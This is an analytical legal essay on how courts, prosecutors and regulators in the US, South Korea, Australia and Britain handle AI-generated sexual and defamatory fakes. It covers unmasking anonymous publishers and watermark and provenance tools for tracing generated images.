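The Act does not punish someone who makes a picture and keeps it, a gap it shares with Ball's scheme. It is stricter than Ball's scheme about jokes when the victim is an adult, because a defendant who meant no harm is still guilty if the picture caused some. Oddly, harm alone is not enough when the victim is a child. Prosecutors must then show that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody, though a jury could usually infer one of these intentions from the picture. The Act also does not define "publish", which is a harder problem in school cases. If a court gave the word its dictionary sense of making something generally known, a boy who sent a fake to one friend by direct message would not have published it, although he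 would have under libel law.

The Act's removal rules mention only an "intimate visual depiction", whereas its criminal provisions also use "digital forgery", so a platform could argue that it has no duty to remove deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service gives a good answer to this argument by pointing out that the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warned platforms of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), the agency also wrote to a dozen nudification sites and told them to comply immediately. A site could obey the removal duty, however, and still make new pictures. The rule also gives platforms a reason to delete lawful material, because they risk a penalty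 for ignoring a valid request but are immune if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticized Congress for passing the bill with minimal debate despite serious free-speech and due-process concerns.

### The first American defendants

James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Act. Beck reconstructs the case from court records in *Fake Images and Real Victims*. Strahler anonymously texted a woman real and AI-generated sexual pictures of her, and sent them to her mother too, while posing as a sympathetic friend. Local police questioned him two days after she complained. He admitted it, and they arrested him on a municipal charge and served him with a protection order. Three months later, one of her colleagues began to receive the pictures. Investigators eventually linked him to at least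 six women.

In April 2026 Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. That September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, as 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. The forgery charge under the new Act concerned adults, so it can account for at most two of those years, less than the headline implies. The same prosecutors' office obtained a 14-year sentence for another man, who had distributed child sexual abuse material and used AI to alter pictures of children he knew, under child pornography laws that long predate the Act (the Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*).

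The Act matters more when the victims are adults and the defendant has not stalked them. In May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two such men under it, a 51-year-old from New Jersey and a 20-year-old from Texas. The older man allegedly posted at least 360 albums of deepfakes depicting about 90 women. The younger allegedly posted about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, including some who were not public figures. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* reports millions of views for the older man's material and nearly a million for the younger's. Each faces up to two years in prison on the charge, which is not much for that number of victims. Both are presumed innocent.

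The Act also lets the government seize property used in the crime. In June 2026 it seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had alerted the Americans, who passed evidence to France under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, and French officers made an arrest in Nice. One seizure like this removes more images than hundreds of individual prosecutions would, though copies can survive elsewhere.

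By July 2026, fourteen months after the criminal provisions took effect, Beck had found three federal defendants. All had either posted to large public audiences or carried on after police intervened. Beck considers the Act useful against such prolific offenders but doubts it will do much about the former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures of one person. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that these cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

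### South Korea's arrests

South Korea has pursued individual offenders on a much larger scale. In August 2024 the public learned of Telegram chat rooms whose members exchanged fake sexual images of women they knew. Police began a crackdown that month, and in the autumn the National Assembly made it a crime even to possess or watch such material. Police have since released totals, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*, The Korea Herald, The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) and The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026).

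| Period | Offences counted | Suspects arrested or booked | Held in custody | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to March 2025 | Deepfakes | 963 | 59 | 69% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | All cybersex crimes | 3,557 | 221 | 47.6% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Deepfakes | 1,438 | 72 | 61.8% |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | All cybersex crimes | 1,506 | 87 | 46.9% |

The first two periods overlap, so the rows can't be added together. They are still evidence against the objection that police cannot find the individuals responsible. In the second crackdown, police took action in 1,462 of 1,827 deepfake cases, or 80%. Most of the suspects knew their victims or at least lived in the same country, which made them easier to find than anonymous account holders in general. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports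 that foreign platforms answered only 58% of Korean police requests for data, and the country has not joined the Budapest Convention.

South Korean courts have often punished deepfake crimes lightly. ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* cites a review of 87 people indicted for these crimes since 2021. Fewer than a third went to prison, and nearly 60% received suspended terms, fines or acquittals, partly because judges were lenient with first offenders who showed remorse. But in October 2024 a Seoul court sentenced the main defendant in a case involving dozens of women, some of them Seoul National University graduates, to ten years in prison, and another man to four (The Korea Times, 2024).

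### Australia's civil penalty and Britain's low charging rate

Australia's online safety regulator can ask a court for a civil penalty, which requires less proof than a conviction. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 plus costs for posting deepfakes of several prominent Australian women. Bae (2025), in *The paradox of digital safety*, calls this the first major case under the country's Online Safety Act. Rotondo had ignored earlier orders to remove the material, and the court had fined him A$25,000 for contempt in 2023. The case took almost two years to reach a penalty. The penalty goes to the government, so the women get a public judgment but no compensation.

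In England and Wales, the 2015 offence of sharing private sexual images required proof of intent to cause distress and excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced that offence. Since January 2024, it has been an offence to share an intimate image, real or fake, without consent, whatever the motive. A further offence, in force since early 2026, covers creating a fake intimate image of an adult or asking someone else to create one, even if the image is never shared.

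About 4% of crimes recorded under the older offence led to a charge, according to figures for January 2019 to July 2022 that Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, obtained from 24 police forces. Those cases mostly involved real images. The newer offences should be easier to prove because motive no longer matters, but that does not help when police can't extract evidence from a phone or a victim withdraws. The creation offence is too recent to have a meaningful charging rate. Still, the gap between 4% and Korea's 80% is too large for the wording of the offence alone to explain. Korean police ran a dedicated national campaign, while British victims usually report to a local force with many other priorities.

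### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

Musk had promised that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he wrote prompts designed to defeat Grok's safeguards and used it to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the suit as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

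xAI's contract claim against Harwood is based on its terms of service, which forbid users to sexualise children or undress real people. The terms also include an indemnity clause, which requires users to cover losses that their conduct causes the company. xAI wants Harwood to pay damages for breaking the terms and to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue it.

An indemnity decides only which party to the contract ultimately bears a loss. The victims never agreed to it, so they could still sue xAI and collect from it, and xAI would then have to recover the money from Harwood. A man facing criminal charges of this kind is likely to be unable to pay. Texas law also requires a contract to state expressly that a customer will cover the company's own negligence, so a general indemnity clause might not cover the award if a jury found that xAI had left out reasonable safeguards.

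The suit may help xAI more as an argument about who is responsible than as a way to recover money, and critics have read it that way. In Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), Mike Masnick, a long-standing defender of Section 230, objects that xAI is suing a user for doing what its own tool allowed, after Musk had promoted Grok's undressing of people by sharing a bikini picture of himself. The objection is fair for adult pictures, but Musk did not promote sexual images of children, and a user who makes them is guilty whatever the company did. If a court finds Harwood guilty, that still would not settle whether xAI was careless too.

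The complaint also says that between January and mid-July 2026, xAI suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house that passes such reports to police. At least 244 arrests followed, according to the complaint, or about one for every 300 reports. Several reports can concern one person, and an arrest can take months, so the share of offenders who escape arrest is lower than this ratio implies. The figures also don't show how many of the reports involved images that Grok had generated.

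A report also has to contain information the police can use. Techdirt describes a separate suit against xAI over a man who allegedly made more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of his stepdaughter. The plaintiffs say that xAI's report included only the original, innocent photograph, and that the company did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the internet address that would have identified him. If this is true, punishing the creator depended on how the operator ran its service. If he had used an open-weight model on his own computer, there would have been no report.

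### Damages on paper and in hand

*Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, points out that the Take It Down Act gives victims no express right to sue. In 2022 Congress had created a civil claim over intimate images, with fixed damages of $150,000 for victims who can't prove their losses. That law did not mention fakes, and the new Act has made it harder to tell whether the claim covers them. A defendant can now argue that Congress uses separate terms for real images and forgeries, and that in 2025 it chose not to add forgeries to the 2022 claim.

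The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexual forgeries a federal right to sue, with fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery is connected to stalking, harassment or assault. The Senate passed it without opposition in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, and sent it to the House. Some states already allow such suits. California's 2019 law set damages of $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 for malice, and the legislature raised the upper limits in 2025.

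Courts have made large awards in cases over real images. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman whose former boyfriend had spread intimate pictures of her, though her lawyer said she was unlikely to collect it. No public body appears to track how much victims of intimate deepfakes have collected, but it is probably little, since most defendants are unlikely to have much money. The DEFIANCE Act's fixed sums would spare victims from having to prove the dollar value of their emotional harm, which might persuade more lawyers to take cases against defendants who have a house or a salary.

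### When the offender is at school

Korean police had caught 506 suspects by late October 2024, of whom 411 were teenagers and 78 were children aged 10 to 14, too young to prosecute (The Korea Times, 2024). Heavier sentences have no effect on the youngest group and little effect on the rest, since juvenile courts try to avoid imprisonment.

American federal law is also poorly suited to juveniles. Federal prosecutors generally can't charge a juvenile unless they certify that the state can't or won't deal with the case, with exceptions mainly for violent and drug crimes. The schoolboys who prompted much of the campaign for the Take It Down Act are therefore among the people least likely to be charged under it, and their cases will mostly go to state juvenile courts. If the victim sues instead, many states make parents pay for a child's deliberate wrongs, but usually only up to a low cap.

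Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects had treated the pictures as entertainment to share with friends and said they had not realised it was a serious offence. Doubling the sentence would not deter a boy who does not know the penalty, but a lesson or a well-publicised arrest at a nearby school might. Schools can also act faster than courts. A student accused of making fakes from photographs of three female classmates in May 2026 had been ordered to change schools by the time police referred his case to prosecutors in July. This often helps victims more than a trial a year later, because they no longer have to share a classroom with the accused student.

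Nearly all of this supports adding rules on the software, at least for casual teenage users. A boy who would give up the first time the software refused his request can be stopped without a criminal record. The case for punishment remains stronger for adults and for teenagers who run channels or sell pictures.

### The Kohls cases and political fakes

Lawmakers have more freedom to punish sexual fakes than political ones. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. Those rulings relied heavily on privacy, and a fake reveals no private fact, but the harm is similar. The Take It Down Act also exempts matters of public concern, which election deepfakes involve almost by definition.

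Christopher Kohls makes political parodies. In July 2024 he posted a video, labelled as a parody, in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris, then the vice president, made statements she had never made. Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody. Kohls later challenged laws in two states.

California's AB 2839 allowed people to sue anyone who maliciously spread materially deceptive election content in the months before a vote. Parodies had to carry a label in type as large as any other text in the video, which Kohls said would fill his screen. Judge Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025. That same month, he rejected the companion law on platforms because of Section 230. He accepted that the state had a strong interest in fair elections but thought AB 2839 restricted far more speech than it needed to,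 because critics could answer a false video with the truth. The law failed even though it put no duties on software and took the approach Ball recommends, which is to hold people who spread a fake liable after the fact.

The Minnesota challenge has produced no ruling on free speech. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's post, sued over the same criminal law that X challenged. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the law while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*). It held that Kohls had no standing because his videos were labelled as parody, so nobody could reasonably take them for real and they were not deepfakes under the statute. Franson had standing because she had shared the video without the label, but she had voted for the law and then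 waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction.

On this reading, a creator who labels a fake is safe, and a distributor who removes the label may commit a crime. This divides responsibility sensibly when the distributor knows the video is fake. But the Minnesota law also covers people who "reasonably should know" that a video is fake, and a voter who receives an unlabelled copy can't see that the original had a label. The law also requires intent to harm a candidate or influence the result, but that protects her only partly, since many people who share political videos hope to influence an election.

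### Why arrests are weak evidence of deterrence

Arrest totals depend on how many people are inclined to offend, how many of them the law deters, and how many of the rest the police catch. If N is the number inclined to offend, d the share deterred and p the chance of arrest for those who go ahead, then

arrests = N × (1 − d) × p.

Arrests can rise whether the number of offenders grows or falls. Suppose 10,000 people are inclined to make fakes, the law deters 20% of them, and police arrest 5% of the remaining 8,000, which gives 400 arrests. If the law deters half of the 10,000 after a crackdown and police arrest 12% of the remaining 5,000, arrests rise to 600 even though there are fewer offenders.

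Korean arrest figures don't establish whether prosecution deters offenders. Arrests for cybersex crimes rose from 2,406 to 3,557 in a year. Police sources told The Korea Herald that the rise was due partly to easier tools and partly to the wider law. In the next crackdown, arrests fell from roughly 300 a month to 200. Deterrence could explain the fall, but so could a smaller police effort or offenders moving to better-hidden channels.

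Reports from victims are slightly better evidence because they depend less directly on police work. Reports of deepfake crimes fell from 17.57 a day in the second week of September 2024 to 2.86 a day in late October. This is the most encouraging figure in the record, but part of the fall must be the end of a backlog, since frightened women were searching for old pictures of themselves in September. Over the following year, police still recorded about four deepfake cases a day. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that 3,052 people aged 19 or under sought help over digital sex crimes of all kinds in 2025, the first annual total above 3,000. Greater willingness to ask for help may account for some of that increase.

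Kohls argued that Minnesota's law would discourage people from sharing his videos, but he could not identify anyone it had discouraged, and other users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

Prosecution stops particular offenders. A local charge and a protection order failed to stop Strahler, but prison will keep him from his victims for years. Where a few people produce a large share of the material, as the two men charged in New York allegedly did, imprisoning them would reduce the supply even if it deterred nobody else. However, prosecution comes only after the harm, sometimes long after. In September 2026 South Korean police arrested a serving officer from a Seoul police station who had allegedly made more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew over more than two years (Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*). If the allegation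 is true, he continued through the national crackdowns despite knowing the law and the penalties better than almost any other offender.

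## Finding out who an anonymous publisher is

Police can get a warrant and take a suspect's phone, but a victim who sues for damages can't. If the material came from an anonymous account, she doesn't yet know whom to sue. American courts let her sue "John Doe", a placeholder for the person she can't name, and use the lawsuit to find out who he is.

### Suing John Doe

Suppose someone with a grudge tells a chatbot to write a news report about the plumber's burglary conviction, and posts it on a social network under a false name. Section 230 does not protect this person, who asked for the accusation and is therefore at least partly its author. The plumber's lawyer files a complaint against John Doe that quotes the post. In federal court, the two sides normally can't demand evidence until they have met to plan the case. They can't meet until the defendant is identified, so the lawyer asks the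 judge for permission to demand evidence early.

The lawyer then sends the social network a subpoena, a legal demand for records. The network usually hands over the details the user gave when he signed up, such as an email address, along with the time of each login and the internet protocol (IP) address it came from. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. Public registers show which internet provider holds it, but only the provider knows which customer was using it at a given minute, so the lawyer subpoenas the provider too. Federal law requires cable companies to warn a customer before they reveal his name, and he normally has a few weeks to object. If he doesn't, the provider supplies his name and address, and the lawyer puts them in the complaint in place of John Doe.

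If nobody objects and both companies are in the United States, the search takes roughly two to six months, and a lawyer might charge $5,000 to $15,000. A contested subpoena can take more than a year and cost several times as much. These rough estimates cover only the search for a name. If the accusation cost the plumber $8,000 in lost work, a sensible lawyer would advise him against the search.

Two Yale law students sued in June 2007 after pseudonymous users abused them on AutoAdmit, a discussion board about law schools. They later subpoenaed AT&T for the identity of one user, who asked the judge to cancel the subpoena. He lost in June 2008, and the students filed an amended complaint that August, fourteen months after suing.

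Some victims of intimate deepfakes can identify the poster more cheaply through copyright law. The owner of a photograph can get a subpoena from a court clerk, without filing a lawsuit, that requires a host platform to identify whoever posted an infringing copy. A victim who took the original selfie owns its copyright, and a fake made from it may infringe that copyright. If a friend took the photograph, the friend usually owns the copyright. The owner must also swear to use the poster's name only to protect the copyright, which makes the subpoena an awkward way to prepare a privacy suit.

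### Where the search fails

No general American law requires platforms or internet providers to keep IP records, and many providers delete them within about a year. A lawyer can immediately write to ask a company to preserve them, but a company that isn't a party to the lawsuit may not have to comply. Someone who discovers a post late may find the records gone.

If the poster used a virtual private network (VPN), which forwards its customers' traffic through its own servers, the platform will have recorded the VPN's IP address instead of the poster's. Many VPN companies operate abroad and say they keep no logs. Even without a VPN, the address may belong to a café, a university or a shared household. Mobile operators often put thousands of customers behind one IP address at a time, and can tell them apart only with an extra number that many websites don't record. In Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales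 (2018), a copyright case, the Ninth Circuit held that paying for the internet connection was not enough to make a man liable. The connection served an adult care home, where residents and visitors could have used it.

American subpoenas have little force against a host platform with no presence in the country. The plaintiff must usually ask a foreign court for help, which may take many months. In 2024 an American federal judge let plaintiffs who were tracing cryptocurrency subpoena three foreign exchanges for customers' names and addresses, but refused to let them send the subpoenas by email, so they had to mail them to the United Kingdom, the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong. A civil subpoena cannot obtain the contents of private messages even from an American platform, because a 1986 privacy law stops platforms from giving them to private litigants. A girl whose classmates shared a picture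 in a group chat therefore has to get it from someone in the chat.

The deadline for suing, often a year from publication in libel cases, may also pass during the search. In most federal courts, a plaintiff who replaces John Doe with a real name after the deadline is too late, because judges don't consider ignorance of a name a mistake that the rules let her correct. California and some other states are more lenient.

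A plaintiff gets a usable name only if the platform kept its records, the IP address leads to an ordinary internet provider, that provider kept its records too, the subscriber is the poster, and the deadline has not passed. If each of these is 80% likely and independent of the others, her chance of getting the name is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. She still has to win in court, so q in the deterrence condition would be lower than 33%.

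### What a judge requires before unmasking anyone

A judge may also refuse to let the plaintiff learn the publisher's name. The New Jersey Superior Court (2001) set out the most influential test in Dendrite v. Doe No. 3. Dendrite sold software to drug companies. In the spring of 2000, a user called "xxplrr" posted nine comments about the company on a Yahoo! message board. Three alleged that it had changed the way it counted revenue, and another alleged that its president was trying to sell the company and had found no buyer. Dendrite sued for libel and asked the court for permission to get the user's identity from Yahoo!.

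The appeals panel held that a plaintiff must first try to notify the anonymous user, including by a message on the same board, and give him time to oppose the request to identify him. She must then quote the exact statements she is suing over and produce evidence for every element of her claim, enough for her to win if nobody contradicted it. If she does this, the judge weighs the strength of her case and her need for the name against the user's right to speak anonymously.

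Dendrite failed because it did not show that the statements had harmed it, although a vice-president swore that they were false. According to EFF's *Dendrite Int'l, Inc. v. Doe No. 3*, the panel thought the usual standard for dismissing a complaint gave anonymous speakers too little protection, because it takes the allegations as true and a plaintiff could meet it simply by writing a competent complaint.

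In Doe v. Cahill (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court simplified the test. Patrick Cahill, a town councillor, had sued over posts on a newspaper's website in which "Proud Citizen" mentioned his "mental deterioration" and suggested he was paranoid. Cahill got the poster's IP address from the newspaper's owner and traced it to Comcast, which warned its customer, who objected. The court kept the notice and evidence requirements but dropped the separate weighing of interests, because it thought a plaintiff with real evidence had already justified the disclosure. A public figure does not need evidence of actual malice at this stage, since he can't show what an unidentified person was thinking. Cahill lost because readers of such a site would have taken the posts as opinion.

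The tests exist because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, and because some plaintiffs care more about learning the speaker's name than about winning damages. *Corporate Cybersmear* (Reder and O'Brien, 2002) described employers who filed John Doe suits to find out which employees were criticising them online. An employer who learns the name can then dismiss the employee and drop the suit. The Dendrite panel wanted to stop plaintiffs from using subpoenas to "harass, intimidate or silence critics" (quoted in The IT Law Wiki).

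Victims of AI fakes can often meet the evidence requirement easily. The plumber can produce a search of court records that shows no conviction, and the schoolgirl can produce the photograph that her classmate altered. The notice requirement is a bigger problem for the schoolgirl, because it warns the boy while the pictures are still on his phone. Notice makes more sense for comments about a company's accounts than for a fake nude, which is not criticism.

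Courts do not all apply these tests. Appeals courts in Pennsylvania and Texas weigh First Amendment interests before unmasking a speaker, but an Illinois appeals court declined to because the state already had its own rule on identifying defendants before a suit (Skadden, 2015). Virginia's Court of Appeals used a looser standard when Hadeed, a carpet cleaning company, asked Yelp to name reviewers it suspected had never been customers. In 2015 the Virginia Supreme Court set that ruling aside for a different reason, holding that Virginia courts could not force a California company to produce documents it kept in California.

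### Recent disputes over unmasking

Hermes (2025), in *The MLRC Digital Review*, reported two disputes in the federal court for northern California in September 2025. Ethan Klein, a YouTuber, accused the moderators of a Reddit forum of infringing his copyright and subpoenaed Reddit and Discord for their identities. The moderators said he wanted to punish them for criticising him and that his followers might attack them. In the other, the Department of Homeland Security subpoenaed Meta to identify Instagram users who had criticised immigration raids and named individual agents. A magistrate judge ordered Meta not to comply while the users challenged the subpoenas.

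Critics have even less protection when a prosecutor uses a grand jury, a panel that investigates crimes in secret and can demand records. Judges generally presume that its subpoenas are legitimate, so anyone who objects has to show otherwise. In November 2026, a group of internet posters sued Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor for Washington, D.C., asking a judge to declare that her "Investigation 18" was a bad-faith attempt to unmask critics of the Trump administration (Naham, 2026, *Pirro's use of 'bad-faith' subpoenas to investigate Trump admin 'critics' must stop*).

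These disputes show a drawback of relying entirely on punishing publishers. Making it easier to unmask someone who posts a fake nude also makes it easier to unmask someone who posts a complaint about the government, because platforms hold the same kind of records on both. A filter that blocks requests to undress people in photographs does not require identifying anyone.

### Norwich Pharmacal orders and section 5

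English courts could order this kind of disclosure before the internet existed. In Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise Commissioners (1973), a drug company knew that others were importing a chemical in breach of its patent, and customs officials knew who they were. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ordered the officials to reveal the names. It held that anyone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have a duty to identify the wrongdoer.

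An applicant for a disclosure order has to show that there is an arguable wrong, that she needs the information to seek redress, and that the respondent was involved and can supply it. The judge also considers whether an order would be proportionate. The applicant does not need evidence for every element of the wrong, but judges do refuse weak requests. In Sheffield Wednesday v Hargreaves (2007), a football club and its directors wanted the identities of fans who had insulted them on a website. The judge ordered disclosure only for the most serious posts and treated the rest as jokes or trivial abuse. The applicant usually pays the platform's costs as well as her own, which can total £10,000 or more. Since 2022, English rules have made it easier to serve these orders on companies abroad, but an American platform may still insist on a subpoena from an American court.

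Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 often lets a victim of libel get a post removed without learning who wrote it. A website operator that wants to keep its defence has 48 hours to forward her complaint to the poster, who then has five days to reply. If he doesn't reply, or refuses to give the operator his name and postal address, the operator must take the post down within another 48 hours. If he gives his details and stands by the post, it stays up, and the operator passes the details on only if he agrees. If he doesn't agree, she needs a Norwich Pharmacal order to get them. The procedure takes less than two weeks and costs her almost nothing, but it brings no compensation. It also covers only defamation, so it is little use against a fake nude.

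### The lawsuit against ClothOff

Tool operators can also hide their identities. ClothOff, a nudification tool, advertised itself as a way to "undress anyone". In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey and her parents sued its operators in federal court, alleging that they left out the safeguards needed to prevent child sexual abuse material (Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025)). She says a classmate used ClothOff in 2023 to turn an Instagram photograph of her at the beach into a fake nude. According to New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station, she wants the court to order the site taken offline and its content deleted.

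She had already sued over the classmate's conduct, mainly to find out what had happened and which photographs he had used. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that people invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves because the case included claims under federal child pornography law. After that, he said, it became extremely difficult to get information from anybody. The threat of prosecution may deter some boys, but here it also kept her from learning what had happened to her pictures.

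The suit against ClothOff names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and a brother and sister, apparently living in Minsk, Belarus, whom The Guardian had linked to the site. ClothOff says that its service cannot be used to make sexual images of minors, but the plaintiff alleges that it can. She also alleges that several other nudification tools run on ClothOff's software. If she can prove that, one judgment might affect all of them.

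Before a court can rule against defendants, the plaintiff has to serve them, which means formally delivering the lawsuit. The Hague Service Convention is a treaty that sets up an official way to do this abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Impossibility of Serving Russian Defendants* notes that using the treaty makes a judgment easier to enforce, but that it limits other methods of service and that foreign authorities can be slow. The treaty does not apply when the defendant's address is unknown, so the judge may approve delivery by email. A completely hidden operator can therefore be easier to serve than one with a known address in an uncooperative country.

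Judges differ in how readily they allow service by email or other alternative methods. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes a New Jersey federal case in which the judge allowed email combined with a website notice after the plaintiffs had investigated the defendant's last known address in China and tried four times to serve an agent in New Jersey. In *Karcz v. El Mezouak* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2026), the same judge allowed an alternative method of service but refused to let the plaintiff demand evidence early. A California judge refused to let a physician serve a libel suit on a website's publisher by email and social media, though the physician can ask again (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Plaintiff’s Motion for Order Authorizing Alternative Service of Process*, 2025). Email is risky even with permission. Goldman's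 *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in which a company won $13 million by default, then lost the judgment because a spam filter had caught the email.

More than a year after the New Jersey girl sued, the plaintiffs do not appear to have completed service, and there appears to be no ruling. Completing service might not achieve much by itself. Van der Sar's *DISH Wants $21m From Pirate IPTV Operators Who Ignored Its Lawsuit* describes a suit by the American broadcaster DISH against two men in North Africa over a pirate television service. A former hosting company identified one of them, and both confirmed by email that they had received the papers. Neither appeared in court, and the service was still selling subscriptions for €70 a year when DISH asked for $21 million.

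Pressure on the companies that such operators depend on has worked better. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of a group of nudification sites, including ClothOff (Belanger, *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*, 2025). Indicator reports that the case has produced two settlements and that 11 sites have shut down in California. Prosecutors can also seize a domain without a defendant appearing in court. In September 2026 a court order allowed prosecutors in New York to seize the domains of 12 websites that sold fake sexual images of about 1,200 people, while their investigations continued (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026).

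Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that the network around ClothOff had disguised its activities from payment companies that ban such businesses. After Meta sued a Hong Kong company over nudification apps it had advertised on Meta's platforms, Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked two more companies to the same apps.

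### How reporters found the man behind MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, which opened in 2018, was the most popular website for deepfake pornography, with more than 650,000 users and over two billion views. Most of its content depicted celebrities, but users also asked for fakes of their wives and partners. In May 2025, CBC News, working with Bellingcat and the Danish publications Politiken and Tjekdet, identified a hospital pharmacist who lived near Toronto as a key person behind the site (CBC's *Canadian pharmacist's double life* (2025)).

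His name had never appeared on the site. The reporters pieced together his role from online data, public records and a forensic analysis of the site. They also confronted him at work and in his car, according to 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*. He did not answer CBC's emails, though tracking software showed he had opened them.

No court identified the person behind Mr. Deepfakes. Sharing deepfake pornography was not then a crime in Canada, so the police had little reason to look for him. The site closed in the same week that reporters contacted him, which suggests that exposure shut it down when the law had not. But the closing notice cited the loss of a service provider and of data (404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*), so the contact from reporters may not have been the only cause.

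Kolina Koltai, a Bellingcat investigator, has since traced a man behind two other deepfake sites, and discusses in 404 Media's *Unmasking Deepfakes Kingpins* why journalists end up doing this work. Few victims could pay for it. A team of reporters spent weeks or months on one site with thousands of victims, and no newsroom would do the same for one picture of one woman. Journalists also name people without a judge first testing the evidence or hearing from the person named, protections that Dendrite gives an anonymous critic. An amateur who copied their methods could easily accuse the wrong man.

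### What the software can add

A victim may not know which tool made the picture. Parents and daughters in Pennsylvania sued a private school and several AI companies over hundreds of sexual deepfakes that male students had allegedly made of at least 59 girls, but the plaintiffs could not name the companies (Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*). Software that leaves traces could help identify both the tool and the user, so Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want courts to treat an untraceable generator as defective.

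The most useful trace is the operator's log. The operator of a hosted model can record the account, IP address, payment details, uploaded photograph, prompt and output. Copying the picture does not affect the log, and the operator can compare a circulating copy with its stored originals even if the copy has been cropped or compressed. A match proves that a particular account requested the picture, but not who was using the account or who later shared the picture. The log is useful only if the operator keeps it and answers requests, and plaintiffs in one suit against xAI say the company did not answer the police. Courts have not settled whether the 1986 privacy law that covers private messages also stops a chatbot company from giving a user's prompts to a civil litigant.

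When a Google model makes an image, Google's watermark, SynthID, changes the pixels very slightly in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can. Google designed it to survive cropping, filters and compression, and it often survives a screenshot, though heavy editing can destroy it. A detection is good evidence that a Google model made or altered the picture, but it does not identify the user. SynthID can also mark text by shifting the model's choice of words. Those marks survive copying and pasting, but the detector needs a fairly long passage, so it would be of little use on a single sentence accusing the plumber of burglary.

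A watermark could identify the user if it carried an account number. Thirty-three bits are enough to give every person on earth a different number. But every lawful picture would also carry its author's number, including an anonymous satirist's. The operator could keep the list that links numbers to accounts and open it only under a court order, which would give the satirist roughly the protection that Dendrite gives a Yahoo! user.

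Signed origin records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The software attaches a record to the file that states what made it and when, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the picture or the record. A valid signature proves which company's software signed the file, but not that the person who uploaded a photograph had any right to it. The record survives an exact copy but not a screenshot, and many platforms strip such data when users upload a file. Of the three kinds of trace, it is the most precise and the easiest to lose, so it helps little with a picture that has passed through several phones.

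An open-weight model can be used without leaving any of these traces. When it runs on a private computer, no operator keeps a log. The user can delete the code that adds a watermark, as Ball pointed out. Researchers have tried training the watermark into the model's parameters instead, but further training can weaken it. The developer can't include a secret signing key in the download, because everyone who downloaded the model could then sign files as the developer.

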